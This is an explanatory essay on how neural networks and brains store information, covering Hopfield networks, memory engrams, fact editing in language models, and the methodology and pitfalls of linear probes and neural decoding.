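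A calculator with a look-up table would represent sums explicitly, and it would fail differently from one that adds in binary, digit by digit. If the table's entry for 7 + 5 is wrong, the calculator gets only that sum wrong. If the binary calculator stops carrying from the lowest digit, every sum of two odd numbers comes out 2 too small. For example, 7 + 5 gives 10 and 3 + 1 gives 2, while 6 + 5 is still 11.

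The hospital robot with the planner also has implicit content. Its links explicitly represent five corridors. These imply that the shortest way from the dock to the laboratory runs through the store, but nothing in the robot represents this until activity has spread from the laboratory's unit. Sometimes a system could never work out what its explicit contents imply, and Simms (2004) notes in *Form and Content in Mental Representation* that lack of time may prevent it. For instance, the rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, but nobody has worked out the answer.

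In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed measuring explicitness by how much computation a particular system needs to extract the information. By this measure, the robot that steers by a table represents the next door more explicitly than the robot with the planner, because it needs one look-up rather than a calculation. Kirsh called this the process view and contrasted it with a structural view, in which explicitness depends on the information having a distinct form in the system. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) combines the two, requiring some structure but treating explicitness as a matter of degree. Baker and colleagues report that neuroscientists often call information explicit when a linear decoder can extract it, which is a process view that assumes one particular method of extraction.

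### Rules that a system only executes

A chess programmer once complained to Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." Opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, although nothing in the program stated this aim. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks where this information could be if the program never constructs a representation of it.

The content of a representation might lie in the order of a program's operations. A program that looks for faults in a circuit may check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. If it is checking the capacitors, the power supply must be fine, and the program needs no separate record of that. Similarly, a chess program might evaluate queen moves only when it finds no aggressive move for a lesser piece. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the queen would come out early.

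The information might also lie partly outside the program. Directions that mention only turns and parked cars can lead a driver to Cummins's house, but she couldn't work out where he lives from them without the streets or a detailed map. The directions can still be wrong, for example if they lead her to the bus depot.

A chess program might contain an instruction to bring the queen out early. Cummins denies that the program would therefore believe that it should do so. It executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. It does represent the positions of the pieces, because it can use those representations as premises in its reasoning and, if it can learn, revise them in light of evidence. The instruction may also be stored in a file on the computer's disk, but there it is a representation for the interpreter, the software that reads and executes the file, not for the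 chess program.

Spitzer thinks that built-in know-how deserves to be called representation. She argues that a calculator meets Dretske's requirements because its circuits carry information, in the everyday sense, about how to add, and its designers gave them that function. She says the same of a female cricket, which finds a mate using a breathing tube that transmits the song of her species and a mechanism that turns her towards each burst of it. In Spitzer's view, the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate.

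But almost any mechanism that does its job would qualify as a tacit representation. In *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey objects that if the whole architecture behind an ability counts as encoding knowledge, we can hardly conceive of a purely mechanical explanation of that ability. Spitzer herself says that a system has its abilities because of its tacit representations but doesn't use them. If a representation has to guide a system by standing in for something, the calculator's circuits aren't representations, however much they contribute to its answers.

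### Two memories in eight units

Connection weights are harder to classify than the calculator's circuits because they change with experience. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a kind of network that illustrates the difficulty and can be small enough to work through by hand. Each unit is in state +1 or −1, and every two units are connected. A unit updates by adding up the other units' states, weighted by the connections between them, and taking the state +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative.

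Suppose we want eight units to store two patterns:

A = (+1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1)

B = (+1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1)

The outer-product rule sets the weight between units i and j by multiplying their states within each pattern and adding the two products:

w_ij = A_i A_j + B_i B_j

Two odd-numbered units agree in both patterns, so the weight between them is 1 + 1 = 2, and the same goes for two even-numbered units. An odd and an even unit agree in A but differ in B, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. Now we put the network into pattern A, but with unit 1 flipped to −1:

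| Unit | State at the start | Total input | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 6 | +1 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | +1 | 2 × (−1 + 1 + 1) = 2 | +1 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | +1 | 2 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 6 | +1 |

One round of updating restores A. The network repairs B in the same way.

Both patterns contribute to every weight. Half of each 2 comes from A and half from B, and each 0 is the sum of two contributions that cancel. To remove A, we would have to subtract its contribution from all 28 connections, which would lower 12 weights from 2 to 1 and 16 from 0 to −1. B would still be stable, but A would not, because each unit in pattern A would receive a total of −1 and flip. So the network can lose one memory and keep the other, although no part of it held only the lost memory.

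The network also has two stable states it wasn't trained on, the negatives of A and B. If all eight units are at −1, each receives −6 and stays there. The rule would have produced exactly the same weights from the negatives, because the two minus signs cancel in every product. Someone who saw only the weights couldn't tell which patterns were used to set them. She might describe the weights without mentioning patterns at all, by saying that the odd units tend to agree with one another and so do the even ones.

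### The dispute over weights

Philosophers call this kind of storage superposed. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) distinguishes it from storage that is merely distributed, where a content spreads over many units but doesn't share them with other contents. Steiner notes that complete overlap is mainly useful for contents that a system isn't currently using. That fits the eight-unit network, whose weights hold A and B together while its units can take on only one at a time.

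Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory uses superposed storage, there are no such things as beliefs. They didn't claim that human memory does work this way. Their argument was that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and effects. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may infer that the butler is lying from his belief that the hotel is closed, or from his belief that the morning train isn't running, and we assume there is a fact about which belief he used. Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true, and could assign no separate part of the network to any one sentence.

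The philosopher Andy Clark disagreed. Stich reports that Clark thought a single belief could still be a cause in a network whose storage is "inextricably mushy". The eight-unit network gives him some support. It can forget A alone, as Henry forgets about the keys. We can also divide the total of 6 that restored unit 1 into 7 from A's contribution to the weights and −1 from B's, but only because we know what we taught the network. The unit receives a single total, and the network uses no separate part to recall A.

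The 1990 argument was about beliefs and allowed that the weights encode information. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, goes further and argues that cognitive science should not treat such built-in dispositions, or receptors, as representations. Simms raises related doubts about weights. They seem to be what reads a network's activations, not something the network reads. They also change only after the network has processed an input, so they can't track the present scene. He suggests that at best they stand in for long-term relationships in the environment.

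Other philosophers think those relationships are enough. *How do Connectionist Networks Compute* bases its account of computation in networks entirely on the ability of weights to represent, and supports this account by analysing the weights of a series of networks. Simms discusses a similar view held by Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who think that weights represent something by resembling its structure.

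Weights sometimes seem to represent things, since the links that the hospital robot's planner uses as a map are connection weights. We can make a similar case for the eight-unit network if its units stand for something. Suppose unit 1 stands for wings and unit 3 for feathers. The weight of 2 between them then matches a regularity in the world, and the network uses it to fill in feathers when it receives only wings. It would wrongly fill in feathers for a winged beetle. So there is a fair case that this weight represents a connection between wings and feathers. The case that any weight represents pattern A is much weaker, although A is what we set out to store.

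### Traces in the brain

The brain's nearest equivalent to weights is the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. A lasting physical trace of a memory is called an engram. In *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia* (2015), Tomás Ryan and colleagues investigated what remains of an engram when an animal can no longer recall the memory. They gave mice a shock in a chamber and used a genetic technique to add light sensitivity to neurons that were active at the time in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Immediately afterwards, they gave some of the mice a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, which neurons need to strengthen synapses long-term.

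A day later, the drugged mice froze much less in the chamber than the others, as if they had forgotten the shock. But when the researchers used light to switch on the labelled neurons in a different chamber, the drugged mice froze about as much as the undrugged ones. Their labelled neurons lacked the extra synaptic strength found in the other mice, but had kept their preferential connections to neurons in the next region that had also been active during training. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the memory lies in the pattern of connections, and that stronger synapses make it possible to retrieve the memory. In a later study by Dheeraj Roy and colleagues (2017), light still brought the memory back eight days after training. When they increased the number of synaptic contact points on the labelled neurons, the chamber alone could bring it back.

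The experimenters switched on the neurons directly, which supplied the activity that recall would normally have to produce, much as we might set all eight units to pattern A by hand. So perhaps all that survived was a route from those neurons to the circuits that produce freezing. The drug may also have left some strengthening in place. Roy's result with the original chamber is harder to explain as only a route to freezing, because the chamber itself had to activate the right cells. Either way, the mice's failure to respond to the chamber did not show that the trace was gone.

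One question about working memory, which holds a few items for seconds, is whether neurons must keep firing to retain them. For *Dynamic Hidden States Underlying Working-Memory-Guided Behavior* (2017), Michael Wolff and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of thirty people who memorised the tilt of two striped patterns. A cue then showed which pattern would be tested. During the delay, the researchers flashed a bright, irrelevant image, expecting the brain's response to depend on temporary changes at its synapses. From that response they could decode the tilt of the cued pattern, but not of the one people could now forget.

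In a second experiment, nineteen people had to remember both patterns, one for an early test and one for a later test. The flash revealed the pattern for the later test too, although the researchers had found no trace of it in the activity just before. They took this as evidence of memory without sustained activity. In *Pinging the Brain with Visual Impulses Reveals Electrically Active, Not Activity-Silent, Working Memories* (2021), Joao Barbosa, Diego Lozano-Soldevilla and Albert Compte reanalysed the data. They could decode the supposedly silent pattern without the flash when they had more statistical power or used the strength of the brain's alpha rhythm instead of raw voltage.

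The brain may still use silent storage for working memory, but the flash experiment is no longer good evidence that it does. The case for silent storage is much stronger for long-term memory. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient's brain until its measurable electrical activity stops, and patients generally wake with their old memories.

### Facts in the weights of language models

Researchers can read and change every weight in a language model whose weights are public, so it ought to be easier to find out where it stores a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), with a method they called causal tracing:

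1. They gave the model GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and saved its activations.
2. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run, restored one saved activation at a time, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

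The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across more than a thousand facts. Restoring a single activation helped most at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, where it recovered 8.7 points. Much of the effect at that token passed through the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token's vector separately. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the feed-forward weights work as a memory that takes a vector for the subject as a key and returns a vector with facts about it as the value.

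To change a fact, they altered one matrix of weights, W. In its simplest form the change is

new W = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here k is the key for, say, the Eiffel Tower, Wk is what the weights currently produce from it, and v is a value that makes the model answer "Rome". The new matrix turns k into v but doesn't change the output for any key at right angles to k. (The published method also accounts for how other keys overlap with k.) The edit adds an outer product to W, like those that stored A and B in the eight-unit network. It generally changes weights throughout the matrix, but its effect is greatest on keys close to k. After such an edit, the model tended to give the new answer even to reworded prompts.

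*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, tested whether successful edits are evidence that causal tracing has found where a model stores facts. They edited facts at different layers of the model GPT-J and compared the success of each edit with the tracing results. Tracing was not a useful guide to the best layer for overwriting a fact, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were related to edit success, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

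An edit succeeds if it changes the model's output, so it can override a fact that the model stores elsewhere. Someone could make the hospital robot avoid the store by erasing a link or by swapping the wires to the dock's two doors, even though the wires don't store the floor plan. Tracing measures the effect of restoring an activation, so it can show that information about the subject passes through a certain point, but not which weights put it there.

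Location still mattered in later work. Phillip Guo and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025), compared several ways of choosing which weights to change. Edits to the components that look up facts about a subject carried over better to other forms of question than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. They also made it harder to retrain the model to give the old answer. This is better evidence about storage than a single changed answer, because blocking only the output should leave the old fact available by other routes.

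*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Wanli Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual tests greatly overstated how well editing works. Many supplied the earlier words of the correct answer while scoring the next one. Under more realistic conditions, success fell from a reported 96.8 per cent to 38.5 per cent, and methods failed badly after a thousand edits in a row. AlphaEdit (Junfeng Fang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the damage by limiting each edit to changes that barely affect the outputs for a sample of other facts.

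An edited model should also change its answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. If it is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy and stop listing it among the sights of Paris. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that edits often failed to change these related answers. If a model says the tower is in Rome but still gives its country as France, it has learned a new answer to one question, but it is doubtful that it has a new belief about the tower.

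### From an activation back to the weights

If we find the eight units in pattern A, the weights may have produced it, or someone may have set all the units by hand. We learn about the weights only from what the activation adds to the input, such as the corrected state of unit 1. Similarly, if a prompt mentions Seattle and we decode "Seattle" from a later layer, we have learned nothing about what the model has stored. If the prompt mentions only the Space Needle, the link to Seattle may come from the model's weights, or from the decoder if a researcher trained it on landmarks and their cities.

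Even when the link does come from the model, the activation doesn't show how the weights encode it. The model may have a compact record of the fact, or it may work out the answer from other things it has learned. The eight units can also settle into the negative of A, a pattern they were never trained on, so a state's appearance on cue doesn't show that the system was trained on it.

It is even riskier to conclude from a missing activation that nothing is stored. While the eight units are in pattern B, an observer who looks only at their states can't tell that the network can also recall A. To find out, she has to try other cues or examine the weights. Changing an activation also doesn't change what is stored. Claude's weights stayed the same when researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", so without the swap the model would return to its original answer.

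## What a linear probe measures

If someone decodes "Seattle" from a later layer of a language model, part of the success may come from the decoder. The most common decoder is the linear probe, and much of the work on probing has tried to separate the probe's contribution from the network's.

### Fitting and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations carry information about whether a sentence has a singular or a plural subject.

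1. She collects sentences and labels each one 1 for a plural subject or 0 for a singular one.
2. She runs the model on each sentence and records the activation h at one layer, say at the word just before the verb. The model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Using most of the sentences, she fits a list of weights w, with one weight for each number in h, and a constant b. She chooses them so that p is as close as possible to 1 for plural subjects and to 0 for singular ones, where

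p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

4. She applies the finished probe to the sentences she held back, counts any p above 0.5 as "plural", and works out how often the probe is right.

Here w·h is the weighted sum. In the earlier example, the direction w is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 2, so b is −2. The activation (3, 1) gives 2.6 − 2 = 0.6, so p is 0.65. If there are more than two categories, the probe computes a weighted sum for each and turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

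The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio brought the method to deep learning for images. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, credit two groups in language research with introducing it independently in 2016. By then, neuroscientists had been training classifiers on brain activity for more than a decade, according to *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021).

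### Why the probe needs new examples

A probe's accuracy on the sentences used to fit it can be perfect even if the labels are meaningless. Three points on a sheet of paper that don't lie on one line can be labelled yes or no in eight ways, and a straight line can produce all eight. With four points, no three of them on a line, a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions label one pair of opposite corners yes and the other pair no, which is why no linear classifier can tell whether two units differ.

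Thomas Cover gave the general rule in 1965. For n points in d dimensions, a linear classifier can produce

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

labellings, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. The points have to be in general position, which means that no flat subspace contains more of them than it must (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). As long as n is no more than d + 1, the formula gives 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. So if a layer produces 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can perfectly fit any labels on 4,000 sentences, including labels from coin tosses. Even with 8,194 sentences, it could fit half of all possible labellings.

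A probe fitted to random labels will be right about half the time on held-out sentences. If a probe gets 900 out of 1,000 held-out sentences right, luck is not a serious explanation, since guessing would typically get between about 484 and 516 right. Held-out accuracy also sets a minimum for the mutual information between the activations and the label. When two labels are equally common, 90 per cent accuracy means that the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about the label, whatever method the probe uses.

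The choice of test data also affects what a probe's accuracy shows. If sentences about the Space Needle appear in both the training and test sets, a probe for cities can learn from the labels that this name goes with Seattle. The researcher can prevent this by keeping all sentences about the test landmarks out of the training set. The probe will then succeed only if the activations for a test landmark resemble those for other landmarks in the same city.

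### What the retina already contains

One might expect later layers to contain more information than earlier ones, but they can't. If X affects Z only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A late layer of a vision network can't carry more information about what was in front of the camera than the earlier layers do, because the image affects it only through them. This is the data processing inequality. It also applies to biological vision, where everything the visual system can learn about an object from the light reaching the eye is already present in the activity of the retina. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the retina recognises objects. Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists call this mistake "decoding from the retina".

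Later layers of a network can make information easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as rows of code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person see the danger in time to run. They tested the idea on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A linear probe on the raw image was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error rate fell to 88 per cent after the third of the network's sixteen blocks, 51 per cent after the thirteenth and 31 per cent after the last.

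Part of this improvement comes from how Alain and Bengio set up the probes. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel of a layer over the whole image, so the first probe received only three numbers (the average red, green and blue) while the last received 2,048. But the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent over six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the network was also rearranging the information into a form that a weighted sum could use.

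Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned "easier to read" into a quantity. They first choose a class of readers V, for example all linear probes. Each reader f looks at X and assigns a probability to every value of Y. The uncertainty that remains for that class is the lowest average surprise that any of its members can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

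Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X gives to such readers:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible reader, but it can be much lower if V is smaller. Suppose two units are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Together they carry 1 bit of mutual information about whether they differ, but no usable information for linear probes. Adding a third unit that is 1 only when both others are 1 raises the usable information to 1 bit and leaves the mutual information unchanged. Computing the third unit has therefore created usable information, although by the data processing inequality computation can't increase mutual information.

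Unlike mutual information, usable information isn't symmetric, since it can be easy to predict Y from X and hard to predict X from Y. This asymmetry depends on the class of readers the researcher chose, so it doesn't by itself show which variable is the representation and which is the thing represented.

### How strong a probe should be

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues rejected the preference for simple probes. They argued that researchers who want to estimate how much information the activations carry should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a weak probe will underestimate it. They also accepted the consequence that the activations can't give an ideal probe more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, because the model computes the activations from the sentence.

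Those who prefer linear probes usually want to know something different, which is what the next stage of the system could read. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, as a single unit in the next layer does in its first step. But Ivanova and colleagues object that most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, so a linear probe doesn't accurately model what follows. For example, the feed-forward part of a language model's layer typically has two sets of weights with a nonlinear function between them, which is enough to compute whether two units differ.

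A linear probe may therefore miss information that the network can easily use, and a stronger probe may find information that the network could use only after much more computation. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an extreme case, in which engineers attach a language model to an already trained image network and train the language model to write captions. The language model could be called a very large probe, but nobody would infer from its captions that the image network knows how to write. Anyone who claims that information is usable should therefore specify which system can use it and explain why the probe resembles that system.

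### Untrained networks and random labels

A probe can also score well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before they had trained it, and its random layers still reduced the probes' error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. Random layers mix their inputs in so many ways that some of the mixtures are useful to a linear classifier. So a probe's 98 per cent accuracy isn't evidence that the network learned anything about digits in training.

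Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported a similar problem for language in 2018. Probes for parts of speech did almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. The trained network did clearly better only when the probes had fewer examples to learn from. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of examples, the probes identified each word and memorised its usual part of speech, such as verb for "walk".

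Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this kind of memorisation. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might count as a preposition and "the" as an adverb. No grammar could help with these labels, so a probe could learn them only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

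The experiment used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 45 parts of speech. The untrained network in the last row has random layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First layer | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| First layer | One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
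| Second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The larger probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined them itself. If so, it was doing some of the grammatical analysis that the researchers hoped to find in ELMo.

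Probes reach similar accuracy on ELMo's two layers and on the untrained network, and the second layer scores lower than the first. But words are harder to identify from the second layer, as the random tags show, so a probe that does well there has to rely more on something other than the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang conclude only that accuracy alone can't show that the first layer represents parts of speech better, not that the second does.

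A low selectivity score can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads properties out of a model by giving it prompts. The method scored 74.48 per cent on randomly assigned part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper indicated that it was the most selective. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that accuracy on random tags can come only from the probe. The table above supports this criticism, since the same kind of linear probe scored from 65.2 to 75.7 per cent on random tags depending on which activations it read. A probe can learn a random tag for each word only if the activations show which word it is, so the control score also depends on the network.

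### The cost of describing the labels

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs, but not how hard it was to reach that performance. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the right label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

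But Bob doesn't start with Alice's trained probe, so the bill has to include the cost of getting it to him. One method adds the cost of describing the probe's weights. Another, called online coding, makes Alice send the labels in blocks. Both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, given the blocks already sent)

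Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, which Alice has to send without any help, and K is the number of possible labels.

In an invented example, Alice sends 100 yes-or-no labels. The probe starts by giving each label a probability of 0.5, so the first ten take 10 bits. If it then gives the right label a probability of 0.9 each time, the other ninety take 13.7 bits, for a total of 23.7. With another set of activations, whose pattern is less obvious, the probe stays at 0.5 until it has seen fifty labels, and the total is 57.6 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed fifty labels to get there instead of ten.

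On the first layer of ELMo, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.5 per cent on real parts of speech and 91.9 per cent on random ones. That difference seems fairly small, but the online code needed 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. They also tested the word vectors that ELMo starts from, before it takes context into account. There the probe did better on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), so selectivity would be negative. This happens because a word's vector at that stage never changes, and neither does its random tag, but its real part of speech can depend on the sentence. The real tags still had the shorter code, 173,000 bits against 302,000, because they follow a pattern, while the probe had to learn the random ones word by word.

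Using description length also makes the choice of probe size matter less, because a large probe that merely memorises gets a long code. It still measures how easily a certain kind of probe can learn the labels. A short code is good evidence of a regular pattern in the activations, but the calculation does not take into account what the network does with that pattern.

### Patterns that travel with the property

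All these tests use new examples of the same kind as the old ones, so a probe can pass them by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. If the researcher probing for plural subjects uses only sentences like "The keys are here", the subject is always the noun nearest the verb. A probe that detects the number of the nearest noun will be perfect on held-out sentences of this type, but wrong on every sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are here", where the two nouns differ in number.

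Researchers can look for such cases deliberately by testing the probe on shifted data. If the probe stays accurate, it is less likely to depend on the accidental pattern the researcher had in mind, though it may depend on another. If it fails, it may have been reading the wrong property, or the model may encode the right one differently in longer sentences. The researcher can train a second probe on the longer sentences to see whether the property is readable there, and compare the two probes' directions. This problem has been particularly hard to solve for probes that are meant to detect whether a statement is true.

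In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many kinds of information present in activations. Researchers have continued to use control tasks since then. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) puts its results in context with Hewitt and Liang's design, which assigns each word a random part of speech. More recent work has also adapted control tasks to patterns other than word identity.

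*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all the states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper scores each probe by the chance that it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. In the main results, all 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they detected something about the states beyond their position.

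*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) takes a similar approach with a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a given class of readers can learn about Y from the activations beyond what another variable W already gives them. W could be the identity of a word, the position of a state, or whether the nearest noun is singular or plural. The researcher has to choose W herself, so she can only rule out the alternatives she thinks of.

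### Decoding from brain scans

Neuroscientists have had much the same argument about brain scans. A functional MRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures changes in blood oxygen in each. Researchers train a linear classifier on these measurements to predict, for example, whether a person was looking at stripes tilted to the left or to the right. If the classifier succeeds on new trials, they often conclude that the brain area represents the tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the assumption behind this inference the decoder's dictum, which holds that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. The inference is still common. *Canonical template tracking*, for instance, treats above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations.

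Ritchie and colleagues think the dictum is false, even though its conclusion is true in their main example. The primary visual cortex does represent the tilt of lines, in columns of cells that prefer the same tilt, and a classifier can decode tilt from scans of this area. But a typical voxel is more than two millimetres across, too coarse to pick out the columns, so it's unclear what the classifier is reading. It might depend on the chance mix of columns in each voxel, on a bias in the way the area maps the visual field, or on activity at the edges of the striped pattern. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they use whatever distinguishes two conditions, even if the brain uses something else.

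Decoding accuracy is a poor guide to how well cells in different brain areas distinguish a feature. Most cells in area V5 respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. Yet in one set of scans, classifiers decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65 per cent from V5. And although cells in one part of a monkey's brain clearly distinguish individual faces, researchers couldn't decode a face's identity from scans of that area.

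One can put the point in terms of evidence. How far a successful decoding should raise our confidence depends on the ratio

P(decodable | represented) / P(decodable | not represented)

Suppose that probes succeed in 95 per cent of the areas that represent a property and in 80 per cent of those that don't. If we thought there was an even chance that a certain area represented the property, a success should raise that only to 54 per cent. If better controls cut the 80 per cent to 20, the same success would raise it to 83 per cent. Control tasks and shifted data are best understood as ways to make it less likely that a probe will succeed for the wrong reason.

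A defender of decoding can reply that a linear classifier is not meant to prove representation by itself. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A neuron that receives signals from many others can compute something like a weighted sum of them. So if a weighted sum of the activity gives the tilt, a neuron further along could extract the tilt in one step. The information would then be in a usable form, which is a good reason to test whether the brain uses it.

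The reply is weak for scans and much stronger for artificial networks. Each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and nothing in the brain reads voxels. A probe on a network's layer receives the same numbers as the next layer, so if the probe succeeds, one additional unit with the right weights could read the property. The objection about blurred measurements therefore doesn't apply to networks, but the objection about greed still does, because the probe's weights need not resemble any weights in the network.

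Ritchie and colleagues prefer to use behaviour as the test. In one approach, researchers measure how far each pattern of brain activity lies from the classifier's boundary between two categories. People respond faster to images whose patterns lie further from the boundary, as expected if their decisions depended on similar distances. The prediction that response times will vary with distance concerns how the brain arranges the information, and it is much more specific than the prediction that a classifier will beat chance.

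Even an accurate decoding can be misleading about format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which the simulated brain stores numbers in binary and the researchers decode them successfully using decimal features. A linear probe can be just as misleading. Suppose three units store the numbers 0 to 7 in binary, so that 5 is (1, 0, 1). The sum

4 × first + 2 × second + third

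gives the right number every time. A researcher with a perfect score might announce that the network represents numbers as magnitudes along a line, when it has only three switches.

### Directions, circles and failed probes

Many researchers who use linear probes assume that networks store information in a form that linear probes can read. Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) stated what is now called the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, many of which took the hypothesis as a working assumption.

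The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. The weak form, that they represent some features this way, is much easier to support and almost impossible to refute. There are good theoretical reasons to expect directions in a network's last layer, because the final step from activations to output is linear. Lee and colleagues stress that the main proofs cover only that layer and so can't justify a linear probe in the middle of the network.

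A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how its labels are defined, as one example in the survey shows. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white stones. Linear probes were 99 per cent accurate when the labels marked each stone as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, but only 62 to 75 per cent accurate when the labels were black and white. From the lower figures alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

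The reason is the same as for the two units. A stone is white if it's mine and White is to move, or if it's yours and Black is to move, so its colour depends on whether two things match, which a weighted sum can't compute. If the researchers had used only positions with White to move, "mine" would always have meant white and "yours" black, and the probe for colour would presumably have done just as well. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation makes sense only for a specified model, layer, feature and set of data.

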